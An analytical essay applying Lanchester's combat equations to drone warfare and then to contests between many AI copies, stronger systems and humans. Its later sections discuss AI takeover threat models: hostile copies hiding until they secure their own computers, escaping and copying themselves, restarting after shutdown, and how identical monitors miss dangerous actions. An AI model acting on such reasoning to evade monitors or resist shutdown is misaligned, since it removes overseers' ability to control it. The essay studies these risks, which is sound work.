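Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help forces hide from their enemies as well as find them. They describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct decoys, send false radio traffic and schedule movements for times when no satellite is overhead. The searching side has to combine evidence from many sensors, which is an NP-hard problem, like choosing which battlefields to clear. Faster computers do not guarantee an answer in time, and they cannot supply information that no sensor collected.

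This prediction weakens the one about quantity. If both sides have to search for targets or fire into areas where they think the enemy is, the fighting follows the linear law more closely, and under that law the 300 beat the 950 easily. The RAND researchers recommend that the US military use both mass and deception. A large force can also use cheap decoys, but an outnumbered force benefits more from each one.

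Suppose each side in the RAND example adds the same number of decoys that look real to the enemy and take as much fire to destroy as real aircraft. If fire falls evenly on all targets, each decoy raises its side's strength by the combined effectiveness of that side's real aircraft, which is 9 × 300 = 2,700 for the better force and 950 for the larger one. With 53 decoys on each side, the better force becomes the stronger one.

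Some defences can disable many cheap drones at once, such as a microwave weapon that disrupts the electronics of every drone in its beam. If one burst disables a tenth of a swarm, it removes 95 drones from a swarm of 950 or 141 from one of 1,410. Adding drones no longer makes each one safer, so the swarm loses one of the two benefits behind the square law. The drones can spread out to avoid the beam, but then fewer may be close enough to attack at the same time.

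*Drones and the Changing Character of War* describes the same problem for soldiers. An army has to gather its forces to take or hold ground, but cheap drones make a gathered force easy to kill. According to the article, armies will therefore disperse, come together quickly to attack, and disperse again. Jensen sees a similar problem in *The Art of Swarming* (2026), but thinks drone swarms can restore the attacker's advantage if commanders have a clear plan for using them.

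### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence about cheap drones, but little of it measures the exponent on numbers. Russia has made heavy use of the Shahed, a slow, noisy drone that flies into its target and explodes. The Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient* puts its cost at about $30,000 and presents data showing that Shaheds are more effective in larger attacks.

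A simpler mechanism could explain this apparent square-law effect. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* also uses salvo equations, which Wayne Hughes developed for missile fights between ships. In these equations, the defender stops a certain number of missiles in each attack and the rest hit. Suppose a city's defences can stop 90 drones in one night. If 100 arrive, ten get through, and if 200 arrive, 110 do. Doubling the attack multiplies the damage by 11 and cuts the cost of each drone that gets through from $300,000 to about $55,000.

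The gain becomes much smaller once the defences are overwhelmed. Doubling the attack from 1,000 drones to 2,000 increases the number that get through from 910 to 1,910, only slightly more than double. No single exponent on numbers fits both cases. Russia also chooses when and where to attack, so its largest attacks may differ from smaller ones in other ways. The data are good evidence for attacking in large groups but do little to support the square law.

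Smaller drones raise the question of what to count as a unit. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video link and which cost about €1,000 each. An army could buy many of them for the price of a few military-grade loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a target. The article finds this argument for buying the cheaper drones compelling only at first glance.

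The choice between cheap weapons and better ones depends partly on whether money or operators are scarce. Suppose a €1,000 drone destroys its target once in 20 flights, while a €50,000 munition succeeds half the time. Destroying one target then costs an average of €20,000 with drones and €100,000 with munitions. But if each flight takes 20 minutes, a drone pilot needs almost seven hours per target, while a munition operator needs 40 minutes. For an army with few pilots, the better weapon may be worth its price.

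A drone that needs a pilot and explodes on its target is closer to ammunition than to a fighting unit. Buying more lets each pilot fight for longer but does not put more drones in the air at once. CNAS (2024) noted that most drones in Ukraine still had human pilots and were not broadly networked. Autonomy would let one crew launch many drones at the same time, as the square law requires. This may be AI's most important contribution to the case for quantity, ahead of the savings from removing cockpits.

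### The case for quality

Some American analysts still want more of the best aircraft. *Stealth isn't Strategy* (Matisek, 2026) cites a Mitchell Institute report that calls for 200 B-21 bombers and 300 F-47 fighters, compared with the 100 and 185 currently planned. The institute wants them to attack bases deep inside enemy territory that would otherwise be safe.

In Lanchester's equations, an aircraft that cannot reach its target is an extreme case: its effectiveness is zero, so adding more of them does not help. The institute also wants more aircraft. Raising the number of F-47s from 185 to 300 would multiply their fighting strength by 2.6 under the square law and by 1.6 under the linear law. Matisek himself favours a "dirty mix" of humans and robots.

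Range is also the reason to be careful with lessons from Ukraine. A drone that can stop a tank a few miles from the front may be useless over the distances of the Pacific. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* discusses Michael O'Hanlon's view that the war has revolutionized close combat, with drones replacing artillery along a static front of about 600 miles. The article distinguishes this from a revolution in how whole armed forces are designed.

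Even where cheap drones work well, an opponent can buy them too. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) suggest that large numbers of cheap systems could help the United States deter or defeat a more numerous enemy. Chinese military authors cited the square law to argue for drone swarms in a March 2026 *PLA Daily* article, which the Army War College's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* summarizes. They add that victory through quantity depends on cost control, mass production, and logistics that keep troops supplied with drones.

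CNAS attributed the lack of a decisive advantage in Ukraine partly to how quickly each side copied the other. If the United States and China have drones of similar quality, the country that can deploy more of them has the advantage. Buying cheap drones could therefore help the United States against an enemy with a few expensive aircraft, but leave it worse off in a long contest with a country that can manufacture more. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones as an example to identify eight bottlenecks that the US military still has to overcome.

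## Many AI copies against fewer, stronger systems or human forces

Running another copy of an AI model takes only a large enough computer and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), whereas another drone has to be manufactured. If the square law applied to running copies, easy copying would be an enormous advantage, but whether it applies depends on what the copies are doing.

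### What would count as a unit and a loss

A unit would be one running copy of the AI. A side loses a unit when somebody shuts the copy down, disconnects its server, blocks its accounts or takes control of it. A copy's effectiveness is the number of enemy units it puts out of action per hour, and its toughness is the effort an opponent needs to find and stop it. Concentration means many copies work against the same opponent at once, as when 100 copies search one company's network for a way in.

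The equations fit best when AI systems command robots that fight each other, such as robotic aircraft. The units are then the robots, not the copies, so a million copies controlling 10,000 drones are a force of 10,000. Extra copies help only by ending the shortage of pilots. A copy running on board a drone is lost when the enemy destroys the drone, whereas a copy in a distant data centre can take over another one. But distant copies need radio links, and an enemy who jams those links may stop every drone at once.

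Lanchester's equations do not apply to a research race, because neither side destroys the other's forces. If one laboratory runs 1,000 AI copies as researchers and another runs 100, the smaller laboratory does not get weaker as the race goes on. The larger one probably makes discoveries faster, but how much faster depends on how well the work divides. Its discoveries could still affect a later fight by making its weapons more effective.

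### Attack and defence of computer networks

Contests over computer networks fall somewhere between these cases. AI copies can disable each other, but an intruder usually wants to reach a target unnoticed rather than destroy the defenders.

Spey and Rogozinski (2024), in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, simulated fights over computer networks for the US Navy. An intruder in their model needs time to enter a network and then to reach its target. If the defenders detect it first, they can throw it out, and it has to start again with a new weapon. The attacker therefore loses time and a weapon, but not a unit. Lanchester's equations describe only attrition, but when the two sides in the model were equally skilled, attacking the enemy's defensive tools or unused weapons was a waste of effort. The best strategy was to attack only targets with some value outside the network. The model is abstract,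 but the lengths of its intrusions follow the same statistical distribution as those of real ones.

Spey and Rogozinski also found that an intruder has to be several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defenders are at detecting it. Suppose an intruder needs 1,000 steps to reach its target. If it has a 1% chance of being caught at each step, it gets through about once in 23,000 attempts. If the chance is 0.1%, it gets through 37% of the time. About 10,600 intruders with the 1% chance would be needed for a 37% chance that at least one succeeds. A tenfold improvement in quality here has the same effect as multiplying the numbers by about 10,600, which in Lanchester's terms is an exponent of only 0.25 on numbers.

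Even this overstates the advantage of numbers, because it treats every attempt as independent. If all the intruders exploit the same software flaw, the defenders can repair it after catching the first one.

Defenders in the same model also get sharply diminishing returns from adding detection tools, so Spey and Rogozinski suggest improving the existing tools instead of adding more of equal quality.

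A report from the Naval Postgraduate School by Schramm, Alderson and colleagues models cyber conflict as a game in which two players discover exploits, or ways to take advantage of software flaws, at random times. A side with more copies searching for flaws would presumably find them sooner, but this advantage of numbers is unrelated to the square law.

### How many copies there could be

The best-known estimate is from Holden Karnofsky, who argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no smarter than humans could still defeat humanity by outnumbering it. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system can use the same computers to run many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation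 used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky's figures for training and running compute were both guesses about a system that might arrive around 2036. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicts that the largest training runs of early 2027 will use about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a fiftieth of Karnofsky's figure. If running a copy still takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, that much compute could run about six million copies for a year.

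Other recent estimates are also mostly in the millions. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, predicts that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about seven million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide partly because it is hard to say how much AI output equals a day of human work. Treating a word of AI output as equal to a word of human thought gives about 80 million workers, while a comparison based on the output GPT-5 needed to complete software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the AI could already do.

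*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimated 6.8 million digital employees for the whole world in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. One of its methods starts from customer spending on AI services, which is a weaker guide to how many copies the hardware could run.

AI 2027 forecasts fewer copies because it counts only those doing AI research at one leading company, using 6% of that company's computing power. Its forecast is 300,000 copies at the start of 2027 and 600,000 at the end.

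The largest disagreement is over which computers to count. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, counted only the computing power used for one training run, on the grounds that rival companies and governments would keep the rest. A commenter objected that the weights might leak, a system might escape and copy itself, or its owner might earn enough to rent most of the world's computers. The narrower count seems right for the first months, but the wider one seems better if the contest lasts much longer.

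Copying an AI system is also no cheaper than the chips needed to run the copy. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to take a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years. After that, they can add computing power only about as fast as the industry builds it.

### A game of theft

A simple game shows what happens when AI systems compete without destroying each other. Alice runs N simple copies, each with a probability p of stealing one coin per turn. Bob runs one advanced system, which has a probability q of stealing C coins per turn. On average Alice gains Np coins and Bob gains Cq, so they are evenly matched when

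N = Cq/p.

If each simple copy has a 1% chance of taking one coin, and the advanced system has a 50% chance of taking 20, Alice needs 1,000 copies to match the advanced system's average of 10 coins.

The game rests on strong assumptions. Both players' systems do exactly what their owners want, act at the same speed and notice every attempted theft. Running them costs nothing. A player is defeated when the coins are gone, but no copies are lost during the game.

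Under this last assumption, doubling Alice's copies doubles her thefts but does not make the copies last longer, because they are never in danger. If the players had to pay to keep their systems running, stealing coins would also reduce the number of opponents able to steal back. This feedback is what produces the square law, so cheap copies would be worth more than in the basic game.

Bob's results also vary more around the average than Alice's. With 1,000 copies, Alice usually steals between 7 and 13 coins in a turn, while Bob steals either 20 or none. If each player starts with 20 coins, Bob has an even chance of taking all of Alice's on the first turn, and Alice has about one chance in 300 of taking all of Bob's. A player with one powerful system can therefore gamble on a quick victory, while a player with many weak ones gets steadier results and does better in a long game.

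Hidden information would probably help the advanced system further, because it could set traps that the simple copies fail to recognize.

### Whether many weaker copies equal one stronger model

In experiments on teams of AI models, how much extra copies add to problem-solving depends mainly on whether somebody can recognize a correct solution.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts and anybody can check the answer. If 14 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%, so together they match a model that succeeds half the time. With 90 copies, the chance is 99%. But a 5% average across many problems can also mean that the model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others. In that case, a thousand copies still solve one in 20.

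When nobody can check the answers, the copies have to vote or persuade each other, and it matters whether they make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this with a formula from survey statistics. If the answers of N copies have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, 30 copies count as 1.9, and no number of copies can count as more than two.

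Bertalanič and Fortuna gave teams of up to 30 copies of a small open model two sets of hard multiple-choice questions and one set of hard mathematics problems. When the copies debated, 30 of them counted as about 1.2 independent agents on the multiple-choice questions and about 1.8 on the mathematics. When each copy instead reviewed only its own earlier answer, 30 counted as about six on the mathematics. Debate had mostly made the copies agree. Mixing three different model families raised the ceiling on the effective number of independent agents from about 1.2 to 1.8 or 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the mathematics.

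These numbers exaggerate the weakness of teams in one way, because copies that all give the right answer also agree with each other, so a perfect team would count as a single agent. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 10% for one copy to between 26% and 28% for a team, but copies that reviewed their own work did about as well as copies that debated.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with single agents on longer tasks, such as browsing the web and repairing software. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways to organize a team, and gave teams and single agents equal computing power.

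On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised the average score from 35% to 63%, because its members could study different documents at the same time. On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third did any necessary work.

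Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent scored above about 45%. Teams whose members worked independently multiplied the estimated extra work caused by errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a central coordinator. The share of tasks that teams failed was only 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Other studies also find diminishing returns but differ on where the gains stop. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites several that found the best results with three to five agents and one that found modest gains up to 40 when the agents simply voted. Qian and colleagues ran teams of more than 1,000 agents, and Bertalanič and Fortuna report that the gains followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based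 Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that varied agents reach the plateau later than identical ones. Li (2026) found in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* that a team of identical agents works well only if the underlying model is capable enough, and attributed larger teams' declining performance to the effort of coordinating.

Most of this evidence comes from small models or from the leading models of 2025, so newer systems may well work together better. It also concerns thinking more than fighting. Thirty riflemen still have 30 rifles even if they all agree about where the enemy is. Likewise, 30 copies that overload a server do 30 times as much damage as one, even if they would all answer a question the same way. The limit on independent opinions matters when the copies have to find a plan or a flaw, and much less once they have found it.

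### One hundred copies against one system

Suppose 100 copies of a weaker model fight one stronger system. The stronger system's quality is its firepower times its toughness, each relative to a single copy's. The table shows what quality it needs to match the 100 copies, and how many copies would match a system with 1,000 times the quality of one copy.

| Numbers exponent | Quality needed to match 100 copies | Copies needed to match a system 1,000 times as good |
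|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 32 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 25 | about 19,300 |

A system that is 1,000 times as good as one copy therefore loses to 100 copies under the square law but beats them easily under the linear law. It would be 1,000 times as good if, for example, it disabled copies about 32 times as fast as one copy could and was about 32 times as hard to disable.

Like a lone soldier, a single system may work at full speed until it fails, so the equations slightly underestimate its strength. In that case, it needs a quality of only about 5,000 to match the 100 copies. With a quality of 1,000 it still loses, but it stops about ten copies first, rather than the five the equations predict.

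The square law would be reasonable if all 100 copies could attack the system at once and it had to find and stop them individually. If the system can force them through a single connection one at a time, the linear law fits better. The exponent of 0.7 comes from land battles, and there is no particular reason to expect it here, although the example of hidden intruders gave an even lower exponent.

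The owner of a fixed set of chips faces a similar choice between running more copies of a model and running faster ones. AI 2027 calculates that 1,000 of the chips it expects in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens (pieces of words) per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Making each copy 30 times as fast therefore reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440.

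If speed only increases firepower, the slow copies are stronger at any exponent above about 0.56. But a fast copy may also be harder to catch. If that makes it 30 times as tough, its quality is 900 times as high, and the slow copies are stronger only at exponents above 1.12. A few fast copies would then be stronger than many slow ones under the linear law but weaker under the square law.

All of these calculations assume that a weaker copy can do the stronger system some harm. If one copy can't, a million copies can't either. Small differences in ability could matter a lot near this threshold. If a model finds a way into a well-defended network once in 10,000 attempts, a million copies of it are a serious threat, but copies of a slightly weaker model that never finds a way in could only serve as a distraction.

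### Shared flaws, restarts and coordination

Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, whereas soldiers differ from each other. An input that makes one copy stop working or change sides may work on all of them. If an opponent has a 30% chance of defeating every copy this way, the copies can win at most 70% of the time, whether there are 100 or 100 million.

A force can reduce the damage from a shared flaw by using different models. If 100 copies are split equally among five models, a flaw that disables one model leaves 80 copies. The force keeps 80% of its strength under the linear law and 64% under the square law. This works only if the models have different flaws, and companies that train on similar data with similar methods may produce models that share many flaws.

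Military researchers have studied a related danger, malware that spreads through an army's equipment while the army is under fire. *Lanchester for Cyber* (Schramm and Gaver, 2013) models this by combining Lanchester's equations with the equations for an epidemic. *Malware Epidemics Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (Draeger and Öttl, 2018) does much the same with malware that copies itself. Under the square law, every extra unit makes the others safer, but in an epidemic a unit's risk grows with the number of infected units it has contact with, so a large, closely connected force can be more vulnerable than a small one.

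Restarting has the opposite effect, because it makes losses temporary. Suppose a side has enough hardware for 100 copies, and restarting a stopped copy takes ten minutes on average. If an enemy stops five copies a minute, the number running falls to about 50 and stays there, because the 50 stopped copies come back at a rate of five a minute. Under Lanchester's basic equations, which allow no reinforcements, the same rate of loss would eliminate all 100 in 20 minutes. With restarts, the enemy has to stop at least ten a minute to keep the number running near zero.

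*Modeling the effects of cyber operations on kinetic battles* (Yildiz, 2014) uses Lanchester models in which a force's ability to fight can drop or recover suddenly, for instance when its communications fail or come back. This may describe a fight between AI systems better than slow attrition does. Lasting damage would come from destroying data centres, cutting off power or taking away access, so in a long conflict it probably makes more sense to count computers than copies.

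AI copies may be better than soldiers at concentrating their fire. They can share what they learn within seconds and switch to a new target together, which the square law requires and human armies find difficult. But coordination adds overhead, which Kim and colleagues found ranged from 58% for agents that worked separately and pooled their results to 515% for agents that answered to a coordinator and also talked to each other.

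Coordination can be worthwhile even when it takes up much of the copies' effort. Suppose it uses half of every copy's effort but lets 100 copies attack together instead of one at a time. An opponent would then need a quality of 5,000 to match them, up from 100. But coordination also creates a weakness, since an opponent who blocks or falsifies the copies' messages can turn one large battle back into many small ones.

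### Who can bring their numbers to bear

Numbers might protect humans from a few very capable AI systems. The world's roughly eight billion people would outnumber a million hostile copies by 8,000 to one. To match them, each copy would have to be 8,000 times as effective as a person under the linear law, and 64 million times as effective under the square law.

But hardly any of the eight billion could take part, because most people cannot find a hostile copy, let alone stop it. If only 10,000 people have the skills and access to do so, the copies outnumber them by 100 to one. To match the copies, each person then has to be 100 times as effective as a copy under the linear law and 10,000 times under the square law. One person can still be far more effective than one copy, since an engineer who can cut the power to a data centre can stop every copy in it.

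Numbers could also help weaker AI systems restrain a stronger one. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will use 3% to 4% of its computing power in 2027 on monitoring, with cheaper models checking about half of what its main models read and write. If each monitor has a 20% chance of noticing a dangerous action, ten independent monitors have an 89% chance of catching it. If the ten are copies of one model and together do no better than two independent monitors, the chance falls to 36%. A company would therefore gain more from a few different monitors than from many identical ones.

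The size of the gap in ability matters at least as much. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that if AI takes months or years, rather than hours or weeks, to go far beyond human ability, several projects will probably improve side by side and none will have a massive lead. The strongest system would then face many others only slightly weaker than itself. If they acted together, it would need a large advantage in quality to defeat them all under either law.

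Some argue that AI systems, not humans, may have the advantage in numbers. Karnofsky argues that hundreds of millions of copies with ordinary human skills could earn money, rent more computers and grow into billions. On this view, the total number and resources of each side decide the outcome. Amodei imagines a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Its lack of bodies would be a limited obstacle, since it could take control of existing robots, build more, or direct people it had never met.

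Neither argument depends on Lanchester's equations, and even in those equations total numbers are a poor guide to the outcome. Copies without robots, money or access to anything important can do research and make plans, but like swordsmen waiting behind the line, they cannot yet fight. Humans have a large advantage at that stage because they control the buildings, the power supply and most of the weapons. Karnofsky acknowledges that people could shut down the few places where most of the servers are, so he expects hostile systems to behave well until they have secured their own computers. If those systems hid successfully, they would have much the same advantage as Deitchman's ambushers, because they could choose their targets while humans had to search for them.

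Karnofsky's argument also assumes that the AI systems coordinate against humans. If they divide, many copies are on the human side. Suppose 60% of equally capable copies turn hostile and the other 40% defend their owners. The hostile copies are 1.5 times as strong as the defenders under the linear law and 2.25 times as strong under the square law, before counting anything humans add. Control of the data centres could reverse a lead that small. If all the copies have the same weights, though, whatever turned the 60% might turn the others too.
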